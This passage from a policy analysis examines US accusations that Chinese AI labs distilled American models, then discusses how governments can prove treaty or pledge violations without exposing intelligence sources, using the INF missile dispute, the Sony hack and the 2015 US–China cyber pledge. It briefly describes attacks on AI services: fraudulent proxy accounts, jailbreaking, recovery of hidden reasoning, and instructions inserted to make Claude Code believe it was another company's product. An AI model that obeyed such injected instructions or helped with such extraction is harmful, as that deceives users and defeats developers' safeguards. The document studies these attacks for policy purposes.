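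Some of the details don't fit the models' release dates. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Nine of the 12 models on DeepSeek's list came out after that, so the original V3 and R1 could not have been trained on their answers. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek published during 2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the "mid-2025" end of the stated period.

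Moonshot's list has problems too. It counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana" separately, although both names refer to the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use them. These mistakes don't undermine the main accusation, but they suggest that whoever compiled the lists didn't check them carefully, which matters because readers can't examine the rest of the evidence.

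The agencies' most important claim about Moonshot is that it took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of this, in June according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Yet the September report from Anthropic, Fable's developer, mentions only Opus by name in its Moonshot case. It states that just one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu abandoned. The report doesn't contradict the agencies, because Anthropic presented only a selection of cases, but it contains no details that confirm their claim.

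### How much the agencies relied on companies

Parts of the advisory closely resemble what Anthropic had already published. Both accounts include MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's request that models narrate their reasoning step by step. The agencies also cite industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts.

Other parts of the advisory must have come from somewhere else. StepFun, one of the six companies the agencies name, does not appear in Anthropic's February or September reports, while Xiaomi and SenseTime appear in the September report but are not among the six. The advisory also covers Google's and xAI's models. According to the advisory, MiniMax inserted instructions to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. Few people other than Anthropic or a spy inside MiniMax could have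 seen this.

If the agencies mostly reviewed the companies' records, they may have caught some errors, but they would have repeated any mistake in how a company linked accounts to a laboratory. The published text doesn't show which claims rest on those records and which on the agencies' own intelligence.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies inferred this awareness and offer no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the companies. CyberScoop says leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. If the agencies used "likely" as US intelligence analysts do, they meant a probability of 55–80%, which leaves a substantial chance that the government didn't know.

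The inference is plausible because the campaigns lasted nearly two years and involved some of China's most prominent AI companies. American developers had also been complaining publicly about DeepSeek since early 2025, so officials who read the news at least knew of the allegation.

Anthropic's report contains some evidence on the other side. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, thought he was using Kimi when he asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu, some of it from cameras outside army buildings. Moonshot passed the request to Claude. DeepSeek did the same with requests from engineers who were building a system for a Chinese police bureau. These users probably would not have sent this material if they had known that an American company would receive it. They may have been ill informed, and a ministry could know about distillation without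 knowing that Chinese companies were passing customers' requests to Claude. Still, whatever Beijing knew does not seem to have reached its police and army contractors.

The agencies don't describe any payment, order or protection from an official, which is the kind of evidence that would show knowing support. But the advisory makes it harder for Beijing to deny knowing about the campaigns from then on.

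### Replies and independent critics

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In its September reply to Bessent, the embassy defended distillation as a practice that developers everywhere use, but did not deny that Chinese companies had distilled American models.

DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not been trained on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-generated text. That denial concerned the original R1 and OpenAI's models, so it doesn't address Anthropic's later claims about Claude.

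Independent experts mostly accept that distillation happened but disagree with the agencies about how much it mattered. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) found strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up with American ones. Toner, who heads the research centre CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, considers Chinese researchers innovative and notes that public information doesn't show how large a role distillation plays.

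Toner's argument seems stronger. The number of requests shows how hard a company tried, but not how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the distilled answers. Anthropic reports that it found large gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the September report doesn't give the results.

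The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no cost estimate of their own.

Critics also question the accusers' motives. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue of distillation to unite Congress, the government and AI companies behind a common agenda. The companies certainly benefit from the issue. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for services that compete with free Chinese models, and Anthropic, which supports limits on chip exports to China, argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. However, Anthropic admitted in September that rivals had defeated its method of hiding Claude's reasoning.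 This admission is more believable because it is embarrassing for a company that sells secure AI services.

CyberScoop also mentions that authors, artists and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. The lawsuits make the accusers' complaint look hypocritical, but they are not evidence of who sent the requests.

A more serious objection is that legitimate use can look like the distillation developers want to stop. Academic researchers distil commercial models fairly often, and developers usually tolerate it if the result won't compete with their products. Companies that test many models also send huge numbers of repetitive questions. Toner warns that stricter detection would probably flag legitimate customers too. The agencies recommend that developers tell safety researchers, but not suspected distillers, when they change the answers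 those users receive. Developers would first have to distinguish the two groups.

### Why proof of distillation doesn't prove weight theft

News reports and politicians often blur the difference between distillation and the theft of model weights. The Washington Examiner described the campaigns in the April memorandum as breaking into American networks, although the passage Asia Times quotes from the memorandum concerns proxy accounts and jailbreaking. A House bill against distillation is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. But distillation cannot take a whole model, as Toner notes, so even a complete record of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would not show that anyone had copied any of a model's weights.

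Heavy distillation suggests, if anything, that a laboratory does not have the weights. With its own copy of Opus, it could generate as many answers as its chips allowed and read the reasoning directly, so it would have little need to run thousands of fraudulent accounts or devise tricks to recover hidden text. This isn't conclusive, because another Chinese organisation might hold a copy that it doesn't share, or the laboratory might have stolen an older model and want answers from the latest one.

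It is doubtful whether distillation would violate a pledge like the 2015 one. American developers treat it as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract dispute. A model's answers are hard to call confidential, since the developer sells them to anyone it accepts as a customer. Using stolen payment cards and passwords is certainly criminal, but a legitimate customer could have bought most of the information obtained that way.

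Hidden reasoning is a better candidate. Anthropic keeps it from customers because it is valuable for training, so an accuser could argue that recovering it through saved signatures amounts to taking a trade secret by computer. Toner also raises the possibility that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data counts as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Settling either argument would take a court ruling or an agreed definition.

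## Proving a violation without exposing intelligence sources

Readers of the September advisory can't tell whether the agencies had no direct evidence of what Chinese officials knew about distillation or had some and kept it secret. Secrecy would be understandable, because the best evidence of what officials knew tends to come from sources that stop working once those officials learn about them.

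An American agency might, for example, intercept a call in which a ministry official thanks a contractor for a set of stolen weights. If an army keeps the stolen model on a private server, the only proof might come from an implant (a hidden program) that a foreign intelligence service has installed in the army's network. Or an engineer at the ministry might tell a foreign handler where the model came from.

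If the accuser publishes the transcript of an intercepted call, the accused ministry learns which telephone line to stop using. From a published file name or screenshot, an army's administrators can learn which server to search. If only four people attended a meeting that an informant described, investigators have four suspects, and the informant may go to prison or be killed. The accuser then loses whatever the source would have reported later, including evidence of the next theft.

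### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. A state faces one when it has evidence about another state's compliance and would gain from others knowing it, but would suffer if everyone knew it. They call the gain an "incrimination benefit" and the harm an "adaptation cost", because the harm comes from others changing their behaviour.

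The decision to publish evidence of a violation is hard only when a government has both something to gain and something to lose. A government with evidence against a close ally usually gains nothing by publishing it. Publishing also loses little if the target already knows about the source or lacks the means to hide better. But governments often face both a potential gain and a potential loss. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that showed mass graves, and Serbian leaders sent people back to dig up the graves and scatter the evidence.

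Even a successful disclosure can make later violations harder to detect. The United States won much support in 1962 by publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Carnegie and Carson quote a warning in an internal memorandum from the following year that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

To protect its sources, an accuser can publish its conclusion and leave out the sensitive details, a practice intelligence officers call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson argue that this often removes the details a court or an inspector needs. They also argue that the accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so an audience that can't examine the source will reasonably suspect manipulation.

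### When publication is worth the cost

A government should publish if the expected gain from being believed exceeds the future intelligence it expects to lose:

(p₁ − p₀) × B > r × L

Here p₀ is the chance that the audience believes a bare accusation, and p₁ is the chance it believes one with the evidence attached. B is the value of being believed. L is the value of what the source would have gone on to report, and r is how much publication raises the chance of losing the source.

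Suppose the source is an implant in a ministry's network. The government would be willing to give up five years of the implant's reporting for the countries that matter to believe it, so B is 5. Publishing raises the chance of belief from 30% to 70%, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 5, or 2 years of reporting. The implant would otherwise last another three years, and publishing makes its loss 80 percentage points more likely. The expected loss is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 years, which is more than the gain, so the government should not publish.

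If the implant would last only two more years, the loss falls to 1.6 years and the government should publish. The break-even point is a remaining life of two and a half years. The decision therefore depends on how long the implant will last, which is hard to predict because a routine replacement of the ministry's servers could end its life next week. The intelligence agency will probably give a longer estimate than diplomats would, because the agency bears the loss from publishing while diplomats get most of the gain.

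The government may do better by publishing other evidence. Suppose a security company has independent evidence that would raise belief to 60% and increase the risk to the implant by only 20 points. With three years left on the implant, the gain is 1.5 years and the loss is 0.6 years. Publishing this evidence is better than either silence or full disclosure, and would still be better if the implant had only two years left.

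### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2008 the United States saw Russia begin testing a new cruise missile. The tests did not obviously break the treaty, because it let each side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land.

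Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, later said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* that Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either kind of test could pass as legal, so the American case depended on showing that both involved the same missile. Analysts needed several years of tests to reach that conclusion.

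The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how slowly the United States made its accusation public. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies in January 2014. That July, the State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation without naming the missile or giving any evidence. Russia denied the charge and complained that it had no details to answer. Outside experts spent the next few years guessing which missile Washington meant. Some suspected the R-500 cruise missile and others a naval missile fired from the wrong launcher, but both guesses were wrong.

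In 2015 the State Department added only that the missile met the treaty's definition of a banned missile. In 2017 it listed the information it had given Russia privately, including Russia's designator for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved, and the coordinates of the tests. Russia therefore knew far more about the accusation than the public did, and could keep claiming publicly that Washington had shown it nothing.

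Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, finally named the missile as the 9M729 in November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia had denied to the Americans until 2017 that the missile existed, according to the Dutch government's 2018 letter to parliament, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*. Naming the missile forced Russia to accept that it existed, but Russia could still say it was legal, and did.

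On 26 November 2018 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the United States had to supply the missile's name, the launches it objected to, and objective data showing that the missile had flown too far. He called the data the most important, according to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018). By then the United States had published the name and said it had given Russia the coordinates. The flight data would also have revealed the most about US intelligence, because it would show how well American sensors can track a Russian missile.

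Coats described the two kinds of test four days later, in what The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) called the most detailed American account so far. He still gave no flight data or images, and did not explain how analysts knew that the missiles were the same. He said Russia kept demanding information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reported Russia's claim that the United States had made up the charge to learn about Russian missiles. Coats's suspicion was reasonable, but an innocent state would also ask for the evidence against it.

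The allies were easier to persuade. The Netherlands announced on 27 November that it could independently confirm the violation. When members of parliament asked what kind of intelligence the government had used, ministers answered that the information was classified. They disclosed only that they had used partners' intelligence as well as their own, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2019), a record of the questions and answers. The confirmation was therefore only partly independent. On 4 December, almost five years after the first briefing, NATO's foreign ministers jointly concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty.

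Russia's foreign ministry replied the next day that it had seen no proof (The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Has Shown No Evidence It Is in Breach* (2018)). Later that month, The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Ryabkov had rejected a one-sided American inspection and called the questions about Russian rocket-making "extremely intrusive". In January Russia displayed the missile to foreign military attachés and said its range was 480 kilometres, according to Forecast International's *Russia Rejects U.S. Demands on 9M729 Elimination* (2019), but observers can't tell how far a missile flies by looking at it parked. The treaty's own inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

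More disclosure probably wouldn't have made Russia confess, but it might have persuaded everyone else sooner. It would also have made it much harder to repeat the claim that Washington had offered nothing.

### The Sony attack

On 24 November 2014, hackers disabled computers at Sony Pictures, and they later published the company's private emails and films. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. It said that the malware resembled earlier North Korean programs, that some internet addresses matched ones North Korea had used, and that the tools resembled those from a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. It added that it could not share everything because it had to protect sources and methods.

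Other hackers could have left each of the published clues. The security company Norse suspected a group that included a former Sony employee. On 7 January the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections and had exposed IP addresses that only North Koreans used. This was a better clue, but the public couldn't check it either.

Eleven days later, *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (Sanger and Fackler, 2015) reported that the National Security Agency had begun breaking into North Korean networks in 2010, which let it follow the country's hackers. According to CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea* (2015), officials told the newspaper that information from this access had helped lead President Obama to blame North Korea directly.

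The report explained why the government had been so confident despite such thin public evidence. It didn't let anyone verify the conclusion, because the officials provided no intercepts to support their account. It also raised the awkward question of why four years of access had not prevented the attack. Still, it gave people who thought the FBI was relying on a few recycled lines of code a reason to reconsider.

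The account was also the kind of disclosure the FBI had been trying to avoid. *Reactions to NYT Story on North Korean Cyber Penetration* (Goldsmith, 2015) quotes the passage describing how the NSA, with help from South Korea and other allies, reached North Korea's networks through Chinese networks and through connections in Malaysia that North Korean hackers favoured. The passage showed North Korea where to look and revealed to China that the Americans had been inside its networks too. How much access the NSA lost as a result is not public.

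### Ways to disclose part of a case

A government that suspects a model theft doesn't have to choose between silence and publishing an intercept.

| Method | What it protects | Whom it can convince | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | the evidence, from everyone except the accused | officials in the accused state | the accused learns what the accuser knows and denies it in public |
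| Sanitised summary | names and techniques | people who already trust the accuser | everyone else sees an assertion |
| Briefing allies | the details, unless an ally leaks them | friendly governments | neutral countries remain unconvinced |
| Indictment | intelligence that prosecutors can replace with ordinary evidence | the press, other countries' prosecutors and, if there is a trial, a court | it takes years, and the defendants rarely appear |
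| A company's matching evidence | the government's own sources | technical experts | it seldom shows what officials knew |
| Confidential expert panel | the details, from everyone outside the panel | states that trust the panel | it may leak, see only selected evidence, or never come into existence |

Even a private protest can expose intelligence sources, because the accused state is usually the one from which the accuser most needs to hide them. In the INF case, the United States reduced this risk by telling Russia things it already knew, such as where it had held its tests, but Russia could still tell from the choice of facts what the United States had seen.

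Another reason to protest privately comes from Carnegie and Carson, who argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making each violation seem more threatening to other states. If the United States announced ten Chinese model thefts in a year, other governments might conclude that everybody was stealing models and that they should too. That is plausible for a new pledge with little history. But silence also has risks. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* documents that the United States knew by late 1978 that Pakistan was buying equipment to enrich uranium. The United States kept the evidence quiet, and Pakistan went on to build nuclear weapons.

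Briefing allies works if they are the only ones who need to be convinced. NATO members had to agree among themselves about the 9M729 missile, and they already shared secrets. Carnegie and Carson describe a harder case on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

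Prosecutors seeking an indictment try to rebuild the case from emails, bank records and other evidence they can show a court. US prosecutors did this with the Sony attack. In September 2018 they announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, and described at length the email and social media accounts behind the operation. This public evidence was much better than what the FBI had offered in 2014, but it came nearly four years after the attack.

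Intelligence can enter a criminal case indirectly. In August 2018 American prosecutors asked the Netherlands for help with a case against Russian intelligence officers. According to a letter from the Dutch government, Dutch prosecutors replied with information based on an official report by the military intelligence service. The service could choose what went into the report and keep its files closed. However, a defence lawyer would want to see those files, and a government that refused might have to drop the charge. There is little risk of this while the defendants stay in Russia or China, but a court is then unlikely ever to test the evidence.

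A company's threat report, such as those Mandiant publishes, can protect a government source especially well because the accused can't easily tell whether the government had a source at all. This protection fails if the government adds even one detail that the company could not have known.

### A body that can keep a secret

Carnegie and Carson favour sharing the intelligence with an international organisation that can keep it confidential. The accusing state gives the details to a few vetted staff, who compare them with other information, decide whether the claim is credible, and publish only their conclusion. This keeps the source hidden without requiring the audience to rely on the accuser's word.

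At first, the United States would not give the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia intelligence that might have linked leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential material, American officials shared more, which helped prosecutors indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. Almost half of the international organisations that Carnegie and Carson surveyed have a confidential way to handle sensitive information.

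The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes aren't hiding weapons work. It mostly checked what member states declared until the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War pushed it to accept intelligence from governments. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) combined new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency with an analysis of every known proliferation case. They found that stronger protection for intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

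The first finding is more convincing than the second. Governments would be expected to share more if they trusted the agency's safes. But the number of suspected facilities could have fallen for other reasons, including the end of the Cold War, which Carnegie and Carson credit with making the reforms politically possible. It could also have fallen because states hid their facilities better.

A confidential body depends on the intelligence governments choose to give it. The United States shares more with the IAEA than anyone else, and *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, says the agency has consequently scrutinized countries such as Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan. A panel on model theft that depended on American intelligence would presumably hear a lot about China and very little about the United States.

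The panel must also be able to disagree with the accuser. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recalls in *The Age of Deception* that his inspectors followed up every intelligence lead they received and found nothing. The United States invaded anyway. A panel can do little to restrain a determined accuser, as this episode shows, but a body that has rejected American intelligence is more believable when it confirms some. The IAEA's findings were valuable because it could send inspectors to look. Experts who could only read the accuser's file would find it much harder to spot a forgery.

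Leaks are the other danger. After someone leaked a graph from the IAEA's Iran investigation to the Associated Press, Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that poorly vetted or carelessly handled information from outsiders could seriously damage the agency's credibility. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control, though risky for both the services and the organisation that receives the information.

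Carnegie and Carson found that such organisations rarely leak, but one official told them that member states expect a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Most members can accept this because the information stays hidden from nearly everyone else. In a case of model theft, though, the country most able to break into the panel's computers might well be the accused.

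### Should public accusations have to meet a standard?

Governments have no agreed rule about how much evidence to publish. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* compared 164 official accusations (109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan). It found no clear shared understanding of how to make such accusations responsibly.

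*Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) treats public attribution as a trade-off that governments must weigh case by case. Officials need to understand the operation, who was behind it, the diplomatic situation, the law and what allies are doing. More accusations aren't always better, and each should serve a goal the government has set beforehand. This advice is sensible for the accuser but less useful to the audience, since a government could follow all of it and publish nothing that anyone can check.

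Eichensehr argues that international law should require a state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. The accuser could do this without publishing everything, for example by releasing the malware and the server addresses so that security companies and other governments could compare them with their own records. She thinks a clear standard for cyberattacks could also help settle international law's general rules on evidence, which remain uncertain.

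The United States, Britain and France have resisted such a duty. The obvious worry is that governments would make fewer accusations, because they often have the most to lose by explaining how they know in the cases they know most about. A rule could also help the accused dismiss evidence as insufficient. Russia would certainly have cited one in the INF dispute, and it probably would have accepted nothing short of the flight data.

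The second worry seems weaker. Russia complained for years without any rule, and a rule would at least have given third countries a way to judge the complaint. The first worry is more serious, and Eichensehr's standard only partly addresses it. Outsiders can corroborate an intrusion, but usually not an intercepted call between two officials. Under her rule, an accuser in a model theft case might be able to say who took the weights but not whether the state knew, which determines whether the state broke its pledge.

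EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends a looser test of "reasonable transparency", under which governments would explain their reasoning but could withhold some evidence. An accusing government could, for instance, state separately how confident it was about the theft and about the accused government's role, and which conclusion rested on secret intelligence. Readers couldn't check that intelligence, but they would know how much of the case depended on it.

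### When the proof comes from the rival's laboratory

If a stolen model never leaves a rival's private servers, the accuser may have to hack those servers to find it. It would then be accusing another state of hacking an AI developer, using evidence it got by hacking one itself. This isn't necessarily a contradiction under a pledge like the one made in 2015, which forbids theft for commercial advantage, because the accuser was checking compliance. But that distinction is unlikely to persuade many foreign audiences.

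Comparing weights makes the problem worse, because someone needs access to both sets of weights. If an American agency copied a Chinese laboratory's model and gave it to an American developer, the developer would receive a competitor's most valuable secret from its own government. That comes very close to what the pledge forbids, whatever the agency intended. It would be better for the developer to lend its weights to the agency. Better still, the agency could calculate summaries of the Chinese model's weights on the laboratory's computers and copy only the summaries, but outsiders would have no way to confirm that it had taken nothing else.

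The accused state could also say that the intruders planted the evidence. Someone who can read files on a server can often write them too, and the accuser could easily get a copy of its own country's model. Even a genuine match between that model and files on the server would therefore not prove theft. A second source unconnected to the break-in, such as an engineer who had worked with the stolen model, would make that defence much less believable, but the accuser would then have to expose the engineer.

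If a pledge banned the theft of AI models for any purpose, an accuser might have to admit its own violation to prove the other side's. The two governments could write in an exception for spying to check compliance, but either side could then break into any AI laboratory and claim to be checking.

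## How compliance with the 2015 US–China pledge was measured

The 2015 US–China pledge is the closest thing to a test of whether anyone can verify a promise not to steal commercial secrets. American officials revealed little of what their intelligence agencies knew about whether China was complying. Public debate about compliance therefore relied mostly on two security companies, CrowdStrike and FireEye, which counted the Chinese break-ins they detected at their customers.

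### Eleven blocked attempts

On 19 October 2015, CrowdStrike announced that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after Obama and Xi announced the pledge. CrowdStrike's timeline showed 11 attempts after the announcement (Addady, 2015, *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement*).

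CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, said the company had high confidence in the attribution partly because of the servers and software the hackers used (Menn 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). The software included Derusbi, a program that analysts had linked to earlier attacks on a defence contractor and the health insurer Anthem.

CrowdStrike blocked every attempt, so the hackers took nothing and left little evidence of what they wanted. It inferred a commercial purpose from the victims' industries. *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof of Ongoing Chinese Economic Cyberattacks* (2015), a post on the blog emptywheel, objected that spies have many security reasons to hack technology companies, as China did when it broke into Google to watch dissidents. Even the drug companies were ambiguous targets, because the US State Department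 had listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure. Even if the hackers had stolen a drug formula, a commercial purpose might not have been clear until a Chinese copy went on sale years later.

Alperovitch soon retreated. *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking* (Carr, 2015) quotes him as saying, "We are not stating anywhere that the Chinese are violating the agreement." Carr, who had also criticised the APT1 report, complained that security companies had never explained how they distinguish Chinese government hackers from Chinese hackers working for themselves. FireEye, CrowdStrike's competitor, thought it was too early to call the activity economic espionage. If Beijing had given an order to stop, three weeks was also a short time for it to reach every unit and contractor.

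### FireEye's monthly counts

The most commonly cited study is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (June 2016). The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network) between early 2013 and May 2016, with 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

FireEye published the monthly figures only as a chart. The table below combines numbers reported in the press with estimates that Chua (2017), in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, read off the chart. The press figures come from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*

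| Month | Active compromises | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| April 2014 | more than 70 | FCW |
| December 2014 | about 35 | Chua |
| August 2015 | about 15 | Chua |
| September 2015 (the pledge) | about 10 | Chua |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 | FCW |

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. On these figures, about four-fifths of the decline between April 2014 and May 2016 had happened by August 2015.

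The chart counts the compromises active in each month, so an intrusion that lasted six months appears six times. This makes the fall harder to interpret, because the count can drop even if hackers break in as often as before. If hackers started ten intrusions a month and stayed in each network for six months, the chart would show 60 active compromises. If victims learned to evict them after one month, it would show only 10.

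FireEye's figures for the last few months are also probably too low. It published its figure for May 2016 in June, but spies can easily stay hidden for several months, so some intrusions would have been discovered only after the study was out.

Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups got into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, but FireEye saw no data theft there. At an American technology company, another group had gathered data on navigation software into compressed files, probably to send them out. At a software company, a group that had packaged navigation files in 2014 came back in early 2016 and looked at files from the same project but transferred nothing.

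None of the ten entries in FireEye's list of these late cases describes business data leaving a network, though two describe hackers preparing files to send. This is consistent with the government honoring its pledge while its spies kept their access, but also with thefts that FireEye interrupted or didn't see. FireEye acknowledged that navigation technology has both military and commercial uses, and that it could not confidently classify such cases without knowing what happened to the data afterwards.

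### What FireEye's customers could and could not show

*Statement for the Record* (Bejtlich, 2015) reports that FireEye had 3,400 customers in 67 countries, including 250 of the Fortune 500. FireEye drew its data from Mandiant's investigations, a monitoring service and customers' security equipment. With so many large American companies as customers, it would probably have noticed a large-scale campaign against them, so its data are fairly good evidence that the mass theft of earlier years had shrunk.

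FireEye's figures are much weaker evidence about small companies, which seldom buy services like FireEye's, and about companies that used a competitor. FireEye also published totals without saying how many customers it was monitoring each month. If it gained customers over the period, the real fall was steeper than the chart suggests, and if it lost some of the most attractive targets, the fall was shallower. FireEye might also have failed to recognize a group that replaced all its tools and servers, and so dropped it from the 72 groups it counted.

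Oren Falkowitz, a former National Security Agency analyst who ran another security company, called FireEye's data a small sample and thought it very hard to infer a rise or fall from it. The number of cases seems less of a problem than how FireEye found them. A fall from more than 70 to fewer than five is too large to be chance, but a bigger sample collected in the same way would miss the same kinds of intrusion.

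The Overseas Security Advisory Council, a partnership between the State Department and American companies, made a similar criticism in an internal report of 27 June 2016. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks ‘Ongoing’*, the council suggested that FireEye might have lost track of recent activity or failed to recognise new methods, and that researchers may detect only a fraction of Chinese intrusions. But its examples of severe attacks in 2015, on the government's personnel office and two health insurers, one of them Anthem, all became public before the pledge, and the hackers took personal data rather than business secrets.

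Chua also checked Hackmageddon, a public log of cyberattacks worldwide. The average number of attacks it recorded each month rose from 73 in 2014 to 85 in 2015 and 88.5 in 2016. But the log covers attackers of every kind from every country, so it is little use for judging China's compliance.

### Official judgements and China's replies

American officials were cautious at first. In September 2015 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called the pledge a "good first step" but answered "No" when asked whether it would end Chinese state-sponsored attacks. The following February he said it "remains to be seen" whether the commitment would moderate China's economic espionage (The Diplomat, 2016). In their annual threat assessment, quoted in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (Schneier, 2016), his agencies wrote that private experts had found limited Chinese activity but had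 not verified that the state sponsored it or that anyone used the stolen data commercially. It is odd that intelligence agencies cited only private experts on this, though they may have wanted to protect their own sources.

After FireEye's study came out, security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). A senior Obama administration official declined to draw that conclusion, saying, "We are still doing an assessment."

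The first formal accusation that China had violated the pledge came under President Trump, on 22 March 2018, two and a half years after the pledge was made. It appeared in the findings of an investigation that the US Trade Representative had opened in August 2017 under Section 301, a trade law that allows the United States to answer unfair foreign practices with tariffs. The finding also helped to justify tariffs, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want evidence from another source. The State Department was less definite. In July 2018 it was still "monitoring" China's adherence, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018).

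On 8 November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official who had been Trump's cybersecurity coordinator, said the pledge "had a marked impact" at first, but that China's behaviour had worsened over the previous year and the Chinese were "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement". The Washington Times report of his remarks (2018) doesn't mention him citing any particular theft. Alperovitch, on the same panel, said CrowdStrike had seen related Chinese attacks fall by more than 90% in the months after the pledge and then return, with targets including law firms, insurers, manufacturers and biotechnology companies.

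Alperovitch's figure is hard to reconcile with FireEye's data, in which most of the decline came before the pledge. The two companies had different customers and may have counted different things.

An increase in Chinese hacking didn't by itself mean that China was breaking the pledge. CrowdStrike ranked China as the most prolific state intruder of early 2018, but the pledge didn't limit the total amount of spying. CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* describes an October 2017 intrusion attempt of a kind the pledge allowed. It targeted a think tank and seemed to concern a military research project.

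China denied the accusations throughout. When CrowdStrike made its accusation in 2015, foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said China opposed all hacking and theft of commercial secrets, and that internet attacks were secretive and crossed borders. In 2017 the Commerce Ministry called the American trade investigation "irresponsible" and "not objective", according to a document at the National Security Archive.

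According to Chua, the Chinese authorities arrested several hackers at the US government's request around the time of the pledge, and later blamed criminals for the theft from the US Office of Personnel Management. The arrests showed willingness to cooperate, but not whether the army and the intelligence services had stopped stealing business secrets.

### Explanations for the decline

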